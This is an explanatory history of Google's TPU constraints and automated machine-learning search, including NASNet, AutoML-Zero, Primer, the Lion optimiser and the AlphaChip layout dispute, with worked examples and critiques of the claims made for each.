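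The memory is in short supply. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of multiyear contracts for memory. The company expects higher costs to push its gross margin down from 74.8% to between 71% and 72%, and plans to change its prices in the following financial year. Google's TPUs need the same general type of memory, so competition from Google doesn't relieve the shortage. A single TPU 8t pod needs two petabytes. Google chose a cheaper grade of memory for the 8t. It holds 12.5% more than Ironwood's memory but is 11.5% slower.

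Electricity is the other limit. Vahdat writes that in today's data centres "power, not just chip supply, is a binding constraint". Google claims up to twice the performance per watt for its eighth-generation TPUs. If that holds up in use, it is worth nearly as much as a second data centre to an operator with a fixed power supply. Such an operator should compare chips by performance per watt, since a chip with a third of the speed is no handicap if it uses less than a third of the power.

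Software has protected Nvidia's position as much as speed has. Researchers and Nvidia's engineers have written a great many kernels in CUDA. Most researchers use PyTorch, a programming framework that grew up on Nvidia's chips, so the code for a new idea usually runs on a GPU right away. TPUs long required Google's own frameworks and a compiler that translates the whole network before it runs. A laboratory that spends billions on chips can afford to rewrite its code for a cheaper chip, but a university group usually can't. Google is trying to remove this obstacle, and in April 2026 it released a preview of PyTorch support for TPUs. According to Gupta and Mugazambi, it runs existing models unchanged.

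### Hooker's hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is not better than its rivals. Deep learning is one of her main examples, because its methods existed for about two decades before there was a suitable chip to run them.

She worries that this is happening to other ideas now. In 2017, Hinton's group proposed capsule networks, in which small groups of units represent an object's position and orientation as well as its presence. Their operations run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, which are optimised for large matrix multiplications. The more specialised the chips become, the harder it becomes to try ideas that do not fit them.

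But suiting parallel hardware may be a real advantage rather than luck. Moving data takes more energy than arithmetic on any electronic chip, so a method that uses each number many times will take less energy to run whatever designers build. Researchers also adapt their ideas to the machines. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. They dropped the recurrent network's word-by-word processing partly because it prevented a chip from working on all the words of a training text at once. Chip designers adapt to new methods in turn, as Google did when it gave up the torus in the 8i to suit mixtures of experts.

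The objection explains why matrix multiplication has remained dominant, but it doesn't fully answer Hooker's concern. Mixtures of experts got their own network only after they had worked well on chips built for other models. Google worked on the 8t and 8i for two years before announcing them, and no company makes that investment for an idea without results. An idea that runs a hundred times slower on existing chips may never produce any. Nobody knows how many good ideas have been lost this way, because the experiments that would show it were impractical to run.

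## Google's AutoML: a network that designs networks, 2016 to 2019

AlexNet learned its own visual features, but people still had to design its layout. By 2016 some of the leading image networks had a hundred layers or more, with connections that skipped some layers, and experts found good layouts mainly by trial and error. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, automated this search by using one neural network to propose layouts for another. Both worked in Google's deep-learning research group, Google Brain, and the company presented their approach in May 2017 under the name AutoML.

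### How the controller learns

Zoph and Le call the designing network the controller. It is a small recurrent network, an LSTM with two layers of 35 units, and it writes a design as a list of choices. For each convolutional layer, it selects the height and width of the detectors (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels each) and their number (24, 36, 48 or 64). The controller computes a probability for each option and draws one at random. That choice becomes its next input, so later choices can depend on earlier ones. The controller also selects which earlier layers feed into each new one. Even without counting the choices of connections, there are 64^15, or about 10^27, possible designs with 15 layers.

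A program then builds the network on the list, trains it on 45,000 images and measures its accuracy on 5,000 others, the validation set. This accuracy is the controller's reward. Backpropagation can't carry it back to the choices, because there is no slope between a detector 3 pixels wide and one 5 pixels wide. Zoph and Le therefore used REINFORCE, a rule from 1992 that needs only the slope of the controller's own probabilities:

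gradient ≈ (1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | earlier choices) × (Rₖ − b)

Here m is the number of designs in a batch, aₜ is the t-th choice in design k, and Rₖ is that design's reward. The symbol ∇ means the gradient, or slope, with respect to the controller's weights, and the baseline b is a running average of earlier rewards. Following this gradient makes the choices in a design more likely if its reward is above b and less likely if it is below.

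Suppose the controller makes only two choices, whether the detectors are 3 or 5 pixels wide and whether there are 24 or 48 of them. It has one adjustable number for each choice, and the sigmoid of that number is the probability of the larger option. Both numbers start at 0, so every option has a probability of 50%. The slope of the log-probability is then +0.5 when the controller picks the larger option and −0.5 when it picks the smaller one. The baseline is 0.80, and the controller draws two designs.

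| Design | Accuracy | Accuracy − baseline | Effect on width | Effect on number of detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pixels, 48 detectors | 0.90 | +0.10 | +0.5 × 0.10 = +0.05 | +0.5 × 0.10 = +0.05 |
| 3 pixels, 48 detectors | 0.70 | −0.10 | −0.5 × −0.10 = +0.05 | +0.5 × −0.10 = −0.05 |
| Average | | | +0.05 | 0 |

With a step size of 10, which is unrealistically large but makes the effect visible, the probability of 5-pixel detectors rises from 50% to 62%. The probability of 48 detectors stays at 50%, as it should, because both designs had 48, so the trial gave no evidence about that choice. Without the baseline, that probability would have risen to 98% just because the controller happened to draw 48 twice.

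For image networks, Zoph and Le used the cube of the accuracy as the reward, which widens the gaps between good designs. An improvement in accuracy from 94% to 95% raises the reward by almost 0.027 instead of 0.01.

### The first searches

The first image task was classifying the photographs in CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories. A hundred copies of the controller each tried eight designs at a time, so 800 GPUs trained 800 networks at once. The designs started at six layers and grew by two after every 1,600 trials. The search trained 12,800 networks in all.

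| Network | Weights, millions | CIFAR-10 test error |
|---|---|---|
| Found by search, 15 layers, no pooling | 4.2 | 5.50% |
| Found by search, 39 layers, with pooling | 7.1 | 4.47% |
| The same with 40 more detectors per layer | 37.4 | 3.65% |
| DenseNet, designed by people | 27.2 | 3.74% |
| DenseNet-BC, designed by people | 25.6 | 3.46% |

The best searched network misclassified nine fewer of the 10,000 test images than the older DenseNet and 19 more than the newer DenseNet-BC. Zoph and Le do not consider the second comparison exact, because DenseNet-BC uses 1-by-1 convolutions to reduce the number of weights and their network does not.

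People also contributed more to the 3.65% error rate than the paper's summary suggests. Zoph and Le fixed the positions of the two pooling layers, had the controller design blocks of three layers instead of single layers, and added the 40 extra detectors per layer after the search. They also tuned the training settings of the winning design. The controller did find useful skip connections in the network without pooling. When Zoph and Le removed them all, the network's error rose from 5.50% to 7.97%.

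The researchers also searched for a recurrent cell, the unit that an LSTM repeats at every time step, using the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word, so lower is better. The new cell reached 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier model. Putting the cell into Google's translation system also improved it slightly. An ordinary LSTM with better regularisation later did better, reaching 57.3 with fewer than half as many weights, according to *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019).

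### NASNet

Training thousands of trial networks on ImageNet would have taken far more computation than training them on CIFAR-10. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues therefore searched for a building block on CIFAR-10 and stacked copies of it into a larger network for ImageNet. They called the result NASNet.

People fixed the overall sequence of blocks, and the controller designed the two kinds of block, called "cells". A normal cell keeps the height and width of the image, and a reduction cell halves them. Each cell combines its inputs in five steps. At each step the controller picks two inputs, an operation for each from a list of 13, and whether to add the results or place them side by side. Designing both cells therefore takes 50 choices, which can be made in about 5 × 10^36 ways, although many of these produce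 the same network.

The search ran for four days on 500 GPUs and tried 20,000 designs, training each small network for 20 passes through the data. The researchers then fully trained the top 250 to find the best one. On ImageNet they measured top-1 accuracy, the share of images the network's first guess gets right. Object detection, which also requires locating the objects, has a separate accuracy score.

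| Task | NASNet | Best network designed by people |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, large networks | 82.7% | 81.5% published, 82.7% unpublished |
| ImageNet, networks for phones | 74.0% | 70.9% |
| Object detection (COCO) | 43.1% | 39.1% |
| CIFAR-10, error | 2.40% | 2.56% |

On ImageNet, NASNet matched the accuracy of SENet, an unpublished rival, while using 23.8 billion multiplications per image instead of 42.3 billion. Its advantage was clearest among small networks, where it was three percentage points more accurate than others that used about the same amount of arithmetic.

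NASNet's four-point lead in object detection came partly from using larger images. It scored 43.1% on images of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels, but 40.7% on images of 800 by 800. The best rival, RetinaNet, scored 39.1% on images whose shorter side was 800 pixels. Much of RetinaNet's success came from a new loss function, which Zoph and colleagues had not yet combined with NASNet.

### One number per trained network

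Zoph and colleagues reported that the 2016 search took 28 days on 800 GPUs, or 22,400 GPU-days. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives two weeks, which would halve the total. Either way, each of the 12,800 trial networks took roughly one or two GPU-days and gave the controller a single number.

Each trial network's reward is based on its accuracy on 5,000 validation images, which can take only 5,001 values, so the reward carries at most about 12 bits of information. The rewards from the whole search would fit into 20 kilobytes. Backpropagation gets far more information from the same training run. For a trial network with seven million weights, it computes seven million slopes thousands of times.

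Hinton described this weakness in *What kind of a graphical model is the brain?* (2005), where he wrote that evolutionary search "suffers from an information bottleneck because fitness is a scalar", meaning a single number. He bet that evolution's main contribution to the brain was a learning algorithm that can use gradients, which lets an animal search more in one lifetime than its species did in its history. Google's controller has the same bottleneck because, although it adjusts its own weights by gradient descent, everything it learns about a design comes from that design's accuracy.

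NASNet's search used less compute than the earlier search, mainly because the trial networks were smaller and trained for less time. It took 2,000 GPU-days on faster GPUs. Zoph and colleagues estimate that the new procedure was about seven times as efficient after adjusting for the difference in hardware.

### "Better machine-learning code"

On 16 October 2017 The Next Web's *Google’s AI can create better machine-learning code than the researchers* (2017) reported that AutoML was better at coding machine-learning systems than the people who had made it. The article cited 82% accuracy in image recognition and 42% against 39% in a harder task, close to NASNet's figures. It described machines "capable of replicating their own programming", but said this was not the beginning of Skynet. In December the analyst Richard Windsor called NASNet an example of an algorithm performing better without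 humans in its training, according to BigDATAwire's *Google AutoML Claims Machine Vision Advance* (2017).

The controller produced a list of 50 choices rather than code, and a program written by people turned that list into a network. Researchers had taken the 13 available operations from earlier papers because those operations were in common use. The winning cells relied heavily on separable convolutions, a kind of convolution that people had invented and that needs less computation. Zoph and colleagues also decided how many cells to stack and how wide to make them.

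For training, people also supplied the labelled images, the goal of classifying them correctly and the gradient-descent method that set the weights. They added a new form of regularisation that randomly disables paths through a cell, more often as training goes on. They reported that it significantly improved NASNet's final accuracy, so comparing NASNet with older networks does not isolate the effect of its layout.

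AutoML in 2017 was not recursive self-improvement, in which each improved system helps build the next. NASNet classifies images and cannot design networks, and the controller kept the layout its makers had given it. Researchers later extended the search to whole training algorithms, and language-model agents eventually wrote real machine-learning code.

In the blog post that BigDATAwire quotes, Google's researchers made the narrower claim that NASNet surpassed "all previous Inception models that we built", referring to Google's own earlier family of image networks. The controller had found a better layout than many skilled people had, but it searched only within a space of layouts that human experts had prepared.

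### Cheaper ways to search

Efficient Neural Architecture Search (ENAS), published in 2018, reduced the computation needed by not training every candidate from scratch. All candidates are parts of one large network and share its weights, so a new design can be tested almost immediately with weights already trained as part of earlier candidates. The controller still learns only from the candidates' accuracy.

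Differentiable Architecture Search (DARTS) removes the bottleneck in a different way. Instead of choosing one operation at each position, it runs all of them and mixes their outputs:

output = p₁ × (output of operation 1) + p₂ × (output of operation 2) + …

The shares p add up to 1, and gradient descent adjusts them along with the weights. When a convolution outputs 2.0, pooling outputs 1.0, and each has a share of 0.5, the mixed output is 1.5. If a higher output would lower the loss, gradient descent increases the convolution's share. A single backward pass computes a slope for every option in the design. At the end, DARTS keeps the operation with the largest share at each position. All the operations have to fit in GPU memory together, so DARTS searches with a smaller network than the one it finally builds.

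Google researchers also returned to evolution, which makes small random changes to good designs and keeps the ones that work best. This method produced AmoebaNet, which had a slightly lower error than NASNet but took even more computation to find. Li and Talwalkar compiled the figures in the table for networks of a few million weights on CIFAR-10, and added two versions of random search in the last two rows.

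| Design or method | How it searches | GPU-days | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet | Controller, separate training | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet | Evolution | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| ENAS | Controller, shared weights | 0.5 | 2.89% |
| DARTS | Gradient descent | 5 | 2.76% |
| Early stopping | Random | 9 | 3.03% |
| Shared weights | Random | 9.7 | 2.85% |

The GPU times are only roughly comparable because the GPUs differed. ENAS's half a day covers a single search, and a later attempt to reproduce its result took six GPU-days. Its error rate is also for one network, while the others are averages over several training runs. Even so, the GPU time needed for a search fell several hundredfold within about two years, while accuracy fell by a few tenths of a percentage point at most.

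### How much did the controller contribute?

Random search draws designs from the same search space with equal probabilities, without a controller, and keeps the best one. In both Google papers, the controller did better than random search. In the NASNet search, the controller's best design was over one percentage point more accurate than the best random one after 20 passes through the training data. But Zoph and colleagues noted that the gap was smaller than in 2016, and partly credited a well-constructed search space.

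Li and Talwalkar thought that later papers had made the comparison with random search too easy. The ENAS paper had tested its method against a single random design, and the DARTS paper against 24 on CIFAR-10. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computing time as their own run of DARTS. One version tried more than 700 designs by using early stopping, which trains many designs briefly, continues with the best quarter for four times as long, and repeats this. The other version used shared weights and came within 0.09 percentage points of the published DARTS result on CIFAR-10, a difference of nine test images. On the Penn Treebank it did slightly better than DARTS, with a perplexity of 55.5 against 55.7.

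These results also have weaknesses. The 2.85% came from the best of six runs, which averaged 2.92%, and a second run on the Penn Treebank reached only 56.5. Li and Talwalkar had also tuned their method through several settings, starting from one that did clearly worse than DARTS. When they reran DARTS, it again did slightly better on images, at 2.78%. A small advantage for the more elaborate method is therefore plausible.

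But many published advantages were no larger than these differences between runs. Li and Talwalkar could not exactly reproduce any of 12 papers on new search methods published at leading conferences since 2018, because code, random seeds or notes on tuning were missing. Quick tests of a design can also mislead. Among four designs from their DARTS run, the one that ranked first after 100 passes through the training data ranked last after 600.

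The success of random search counts against the idea that the controller had learned to design networks as an expert does. If random draws from a search space are nearly as good as the controller's, most of the skill came from the people who designed the search space. Random search is also automated, so AutoML can still save labour.

### The energy estimate and its correction

Architecture search became notorious in 2019, when Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum estimated in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* that one search had emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide equivalent, about five times the lifetime emissions of an average car, including fuel. This was Google's search for the Evolved Transformer, a variant of the transformer for translating text, not its search for NASNet.

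Google had reported that the search took 979 million training steps and that 300,000 steps of its base model took 10 hours on one TPU core. TPUs' power consumption was not public, so Strubell and colleagues based their emissions estimate on GPUs. They assumed that each step took as long as a step of the large transformer on eight GPUs, which gave 274,120 hours. They multiplied this by the measured power of the eight-GPU machine, by 1.58 for cooling and other overheads in an average data centre, and by the average emissions per unit of American electricity.

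Two years later Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, put the true figure at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. Google had run the search on 200 TPUs for less than a week, using small models on a reduced task, and had enlarged only the best ones. The earlier estimate assumed full-size models, which made it 18.7 times too high even for an average organisation. The rest of the difference came from Google's TPUs and its more efficient data centre.

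Several of the people who made this correction, including Le and Dean, worked at Google, and one of them, David So, had led the search. They had a reason to want a low figure, but they also had measurements that outsiders lacked, and their explanation of the error is specific. Strubell and colleagues could hardly have avoided the error, because the original paper did not make it obvious that the search used small models. Patterson and colleagues therefore asked researchers to publish their energy use.

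The correction also means comparing the search's emissions with the savings from using its result, because a search happens once for a type of problem, not every time someone trains a model. Patterson and colleagues calculate that using the Evolved Transformer cut emissions from training Meena, a Google chatbot, by 48.5 tonnes, about 15 times what the search had emitted. This assumes that Google would otherwise have trained an equally good Meena with the ordinary transformer.

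The correction does not affect Strubell and colleagues' other complaint, that expensive training shuts many researchers out, and Patterson and colleagues agreed with it. Strubell and colleagues estimated that the search would cost up to about $147,000, even on rented TPUs, to improve a standard translation score by 0.1 points. Few university groups could spend that much on one experiment.

### What Google promised and what spread

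When Google announced AutoML in May 2017, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that only a few people with PhDs could design neural networks. He hoped that within three to five years hundreds of thousands of developers would be able to design new ones for their own needs. In 2018 Jeff Dean suggested that a hundred times more computing power could replace machine-learning expertise, giving architecture search as his only example.

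In January 2018, Google launched its first AutoML product, *Cloud AutoML*, which let customers train image classifiers on their own labelled pictures through a drag-and-drop page. A simple model was ready in minutes and a full one within a day. Disney used it to label products by character, and the Zoological Society of London planned to use it to identify animals in millions of camera-trap photographs.

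The service combined architecture search with transfer learning, which starts from a network already trained on a large dataset and adjusts its weights to a new task. Google reported that the resulting models made fewer errors on public datasets than its generic image service. That comparison does not show whether architecture search improved on transfer learning alone.

Critics doubted that most developers needed a new layout. A new design has no trained weights, so developers must train it from scratch, which takes far more data than a small business usually has. Transfer learning reuses trained weights and may need only a few hundred or a few thousand pictures. Nobody had shown that each dataset has its own best layout, and NASNet was evidence against this, since a cell found on tiny photographs also worked on ImageNet. The critics added that Google rents out computing power and so profits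 from the belief that more of it can replace expertise.

The two methods can work together, however, if a few well-funded groups search for good designs and publish them with their trained weights for others to adapt. This is closer to what happened than Pichai's forecast. EfficientNet, a family of image classifiers that Google researchers developed with architecture search in 2019, became one of the most widely used results. Patterson and colleagues report that by 2021, programmers had copied the code for EfficientNet and a related family of object detectors more than 4,000 times on GitHub, a site for sharing software.

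Many more developers gained access to neural networks, as Pichai had hoped, but mostly by adapting trained networks or using them as they were. This went furthest with language models, because a user can give them a new task in words without training anything. These models are built on the transformer, an architecture designed by people.

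## Searching for training algorithms and chip layouts, 2019 to 2024

Zoph and Le's controller chose a network's architecture but did not search for alternatives to backpropagation or gradient descent. Over the next few years, Google researchers extended automated search to the operations inside the transformer, the rule that updates the weights and, in one experiment, the whole learning procedure. Another group at Google trained a neural network to arrange the components of chips, including the company's own TPUs.

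### AutoML-Zero

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) represented each learning algorithm as a short program with three parts. The first sets the starting values, the second predicts an answer from an example, and the third uses the correct answer to adjust the stored values. Each line applies one operation to numbers, vectors or matrices in a small memory. The researchers allowed 65 operations that people typically learn by high school, and deliberately left out derivatives and all machine-learning concepts.

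The search starts with a population of empty programs. In each cycle it picks about ten at random, copies the best one, makes a random change to the copy and discards the oldest program in the population. A change can add or delete a line, rewrite one of the three parts, or alter a single input to a line.

Good programs are extremely rare in such a space. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, only one random program in ten million did better than a standard human-written method. Evolutionary search found such programs five times as often, and its advantage over random search grew on harder problems. In the search spaces that Li and Talwalkar studied, by contrast, random search had come close to the best methods.

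In their best-known experiment, Real and colleagues generated data from small two-layer networks with random weights, and let the search use only the operations such networks need. When all the data came from one network, the winning program just contained that network's weights as constants. With data from 100 different networks, no single set of weights could fit them all, and the search produced a program that learned the weights for each one by backpropagation.

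| Step in the evolved program | Role |
|---|---|
| hidden totals = lower weights × inputs | Weighted sums |
| hidden outputs = maximum of 0 and hidden totals | Rectified linear units |
| prediction = upper weights × hidden outputs | Network's output |
| error = correct answer − prediction | Comparison with the answer |
| signal = step size × error, or 0 for units that are off | Slope of the rectified units |
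| change in lower weights = signal × upper weights × inputs | Gradient descent |
| change in upper weights = signal | Approximate gradient descent |

The last line is only approximate because the exact gradient would also multiply the signal by the hidden unit's output.

Real and colleagues then allowed nearly all the operations and searched on pairs of CIFAR-10 categories, with each image reduced to between 8 and 256 numbers. In 13 of 20 searches, the resulting program beat a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. On full-size images, the best program was right 84.1% of the time, against 82.2% for the network. The program added noise to its inputs, scaled every gradient to the same length and made predictions with the sum of all the weights it had held during training. Researchers already knew versions of all these techniques.

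The programs also adapted to their tasks. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 searches produced programs that added noise to the hidden units, which works somewhat like dropout. None of the 30 searches with 800 examples produced such a program.

These results fell far short of designing a competitive network, since distinguishing two kinds of small image was an easy task by 2020. The programs could not express convolution, and they had no loops, so the search would have had to discover each additional layer separately. People also had to work out what the programs did. For example, a program might multiply two numbers whose product happened to be a good step size for the search tasks. It would then fail on other tasks until someone noticed and replaced the product with an adjustable constant.

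### The Evolved Transformer and Primer

Other searches at Google started from the transformer instead of from scratch. In a transformer, every token has a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. The attention step compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens to calculate how much of each value to use. A small fully connected network then processes the result.

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Le and Liang, 2019) describes an evolutionary search for improvements in translation that began with a population of copies of the transformer. The search space contained about 7 × 10^115 designs. The researchers found no smaller task that predicted translation quality well, so they trained each candidate briefly and continued training only those that did better than average.

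The winning design added pairs of convolutions at the bottom of both the encoder, which reads the source sentence, and the decoder, which writes the translation. In *Applying AutoML to Transformer Architectures*, So (2019) took this as a sign of the design's strength, because the search had designed the two parts separately. The Evolved Transformer matched the quality of the original large transformer with 37.6% fewer weights. Two years later, *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) presented a gradient-based search that cost about $1,250 per run and produced a design that did slightly better than the Evolved Transformer in three of four comparisons.

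For *Primer*, So, Mańke and colleagues (2021) used smaller building blocks, such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication, so that the search could change the inside of the attention step. But 78% of random programs as long as the transformer became numerically unstable within five minutes of training, so this search, too, had to start from the transformer.

Two changes brought most of the improvement. The first squares the output of the rectified units in the fully connected part, so a total of 3 becomes 9, a total of 0.5 becomes 0.25, and a negative total still gives 0. The second adds a small convolution that mixes each number in a token's query, key and value with the corresponding numbers of the two preceding tokens. Both make each training step slower, but the model needs far fewer steps.

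David So and colleagues reported that, in a comparison of models with 537 million weights, Primer reached the quality of the original model with 4.2 times less computation.

| Perplexity to reach | Original transformer, TPU v3 hours | Transformer with earlier human improvements | Primer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.25 | 15,700 | 4,600 | 3,800 |
| 12.69 | – | 16,500 | 8,300 |

Improvements that people had already made to the transformer account for most of the 4.2-fold saving. They cut the time to a perplexity of 13.25 by a factor of 3.4, and Primer cut it by another factor of 1.2. But at the harder target, Primer took half as long as the improved transformer. David So and his colleagues warned that the saving grows the longer models of a fixed size train, so anyone could inflate it by training the older model longer than necessary. They also noted that their largest model, with 1.9 billion weights,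 was orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models.

Other researchers tested whether such changes help outside the experiments that produced them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) compared dozens of variants with a baseline of 223 million weights. Most variants had about as many weights as the baseline or used about as much arithmetic. Most did not help, and the Evolved Transformer was in a group that generally performed poorly. However, nearly all variants used the same training settings, and the Evolved Transformer had originally worked best with a different schedule of step sizes than the ordinary transformer. The test therefore shows that switching to the Evolved Transformer without changing the settings did not improve results, but it may understate how well the design can perform with its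 own settings.

Five years later, *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 changes proposed after 2021. Only two gave a statistically reliable improvement in models with 1.2 billion weights, and one of those failed to train stably at 3 billion. People design most such changes, so the changes found by automated search are not the only ones that fail to transfer.

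Some large models use squared rectified units, including Nvidia's Nemotron-4 language models of 2024. Many others, such as Meta's Llama models, use a gated activation function that people designed. Neither the Evolved Transformer's layout nor Primer's convolutions became standard.

### Lion and the update rule

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for a better optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. The search started from AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and rewrote it using 45 mathematical functions.

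The winning program contained some odd lines, including an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine that served no purpose. Three other lines squared a number, took the square root and divided the original number by the result, a roundabout way of finding its sign. Chen and colleagues removed what made no difference and called the rule that remained Lion. Leaving out the shrinking of the weights and Adam's correction for its first steps, the two rules are:

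Adam: m ← 0.9m + 0.1g, v ← 0.999v + 0.001g², then w ← w − η × m/√v

Lion: w ← w − η × sign(0.9m + 0.1g), then m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

Here w is the weight, g is its current gradient and η is the step size. m is a running average of recent gradients, and v is a running average of their squares. Suppose m is 0.02, v is 0.0016 and the new gradient g is −0.10. Lion needs a smaller step size than Adam, so the example uses 0.0001 for Lion and 0.001 for Adam.

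| Step | Adam | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| Mix average and gradient | 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × (−0.10) = 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Average the squares | 0.999 × 0.0016 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00161 | – |
| Find the update | 0.008/√0.00161 = 0.20 | sign(0.008) = 1 |
| Change the weight | −0.001 × 0.20 = −0.0002 | −0.0001 × 1 = −0.0001 |
| Store the average | 0.008 | 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × (−0.10) = 0.0188 |

Adam makes a small change when recent gradients have mixed signs. Lion changes every weight by the same amount, and the gradients determine only whether the weight goes up or down. If the gradient were −0.20 instead, Adam would raise the weight by 0.00005 and Lion would raise it by 0.0001.

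Lion doesn't keep Adam's second average, so training needs about 12 bytes of memory per weight instead of 16. One image model that needed at least 16 TPUs with AdamW fitted on 8 with Lion.

Lion's gains depended on the model and the data. On ImageNet, an image transformer reached 77.4% accuracy with Lion and 75.5% with AdamW. When Chen and colleagues altered the training images more strongly, the gap shrank to 0.7 points, and for a convolutional network it was 0.1 points. Lion cut the computation for training an image generator by a factor of 2.3. It reduced computation by up to half for language models trained on small collections of text. But on a dataset of 1.6 trillion tokens, models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights reached the same perplexity with Lion as with Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam.

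Lion's advantage also depended on batch size. With 32,000 images per batch, its accuracy was 2.5 points higher than AdamW's, but Chen and colleagues expected no advantage with batches smaller than 64. Lion therefore suits training on many chips, which usually involves large batches. Google adopted Lion for a model that predicts clicks on search advertisements, but Lion did not replace AdamW as the usual choice for large language models.

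Before Lion, a hand-designed method called signSGD also used only the sign, with a different rule for the running average. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a separate evolutionary search that also found an optimizer with sign-based updates, though this one kept Adam's average of the squares. According to the survey *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), the sign's abrupt jump between −1 and 1 can keep some models from converging.

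Another approach replaces the formula with a neural network that takes in the gradients and outputs the changes in the weights. The largest attempt is VeLO, which Google researchers published in 2022. They used about 4,000 TPU-months to train it, aiming to make tuning unnecessary. They reported that it did poorly on models with more than about 500 million weights and on very long training runs. Rezk and colleagues tested it independently in 2023 and found that it still needed some tuning and was not reliably faster or better than ordinary optimisers. Chen and colleagues attribute the general weakness of learned optimisers to training on a limited number of small tasks. A formula such as Lion's also has the advantage that people can read and simplify it.

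### How AlphaChip places blocks

In June 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described a chip layout system in *Nature*, which Google later named AlphaChip. Engineers first decide what the chip will compute and produce a netlist, which lists the components in each section and the wires between them. The large components, mostly blocks of memory, are called macros, and there may be hundreds of them among millions of tiny logic cells.

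AlphaChip's neural network places the macros on a grid one at a time, computing a probability for every free position. A conventional program then arranges the small cells in groups around them, and the finished layout receives a score:

score = −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density)

The constants λ and γ set the weights of the other two terms, congestion and density. Congestion measures how many wires compete for the same space, and density measures how tightly components are packed. The wire length is estimated as the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle around the components that a wire connects. For components at positions (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4), the rectangle is 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7. Moving the last component to (1, 2) reduces it to 5.

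The network gets no reward until all the macros are in place. Like Zoph and Le's controller, it then becomes more likely to repeat the choices that led to good layouts. Unlike the controller, it can pretrain on other sections of chips and apply what it learned to a new one. etn.se's *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign* reports the claim by the network's makers that it gets better and faster with experience.

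Mirhoseini and colleagues claimed that the method took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human experts in power use, performance and area, and that Google had used it for its next TPU. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*, Google's DeepMind division later called the layouts "superhuman", and three generations of TPUs have had AlphaChip layouts. Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch, puts the number at four and reports that one ring-shaped arrangement surprised engineers before it proved better than the usual kind.

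### The dispute over AlphaChip

The first doubts about the method came from inside Google. In 2022 some of the company's researchers wrote a paper arguing that simpler methods did as well or better, but Google declined to publish it. Earlier that year Google had released part of the method's code, which allowed outsiders to start testing it.

Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California San Diego published their assessment in 2023. They reconstructed missing parts of the code and compared Google's method with human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing is a decades-old method that moves components at random, keeps improvements and accepts some worse layouts early on to avoid getting stuck. In their tests, it usually beat Google's method. They also found that Google's code used starting positions from a commercial layout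 program to group the small cells, and that its results got worse without those positions. Kahng had written an approving commentary for *Nature* in 2021 but later withdrew it.

Igor Markov, a specialist in chip-design software, went further in a critique that first appeared in 2023. He argued that the *Nature* paper omitted methods and data needed to reproduce its results, compared the system with weak alternatives and did not support its main claims. By the time *Communications of the ACM* published a version in November 2024, he worked at Synopsys, which sells competing software.

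*Nature* added a note to the paper in September 2023, warning readers that the paper's performance claims were in question and under investigation. A year later the journal removed the note and published an addendum with more information about the method. Google also released a pretrained version of the network.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied to the critics in November 2024. They objected that the San Diego group had not pretrained the network, had used much less computing power, had stopped training too early and had tested the method on chips made with older manufacturing processes. They added that Google would not keep using AlphaChip for its TPUs if it did not work.

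The objection about pretraining is important because learning from earlier layouts was central to the 2021 claim. A test without pretraining cannot show how well the full method works. But Google has not published the TPU designs on which it pretrained the network, so outsiders cannot repeat the original experiment. Google's continued use of AlphaChip is good evidence that the method produces usable layouts, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning beats the best alternatives, since nobody outside Google can run simulated annealing or commercial software on the same TPU sections with the same amount of computing.

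Goldie and Mirhoseini founded Ricursive Intelligence in late 2025 to automate more of chip design. Infobae reports that it soon raised $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion, with Nvidia among the investors. The company says it optimises the whole chip at once, instead of dividing it into dozens of sections as is usual.

### Cheap scores and prepared search spaces

All these searches depended on a score that a computer could calculate many times without human judgement, and on a set of options that people had prepared.

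| Search | What people supplied | Automatic score | Work per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | 65 operations and a three-part program | Error on small tasks | Less than a millisecond on a CPU core |
| Evolved Transformer | Layer types and the transformer | Perplexity in translation | Up to about 10 hours on a TPU v2 |
| Primer | Basic operations and the transformer | Perplexity on text | 1.1 hours on a TPU v2, on average |
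| Lion | 45 functions and AdamW | Results of small models | Up to 20 minutes on a TPU v2 |
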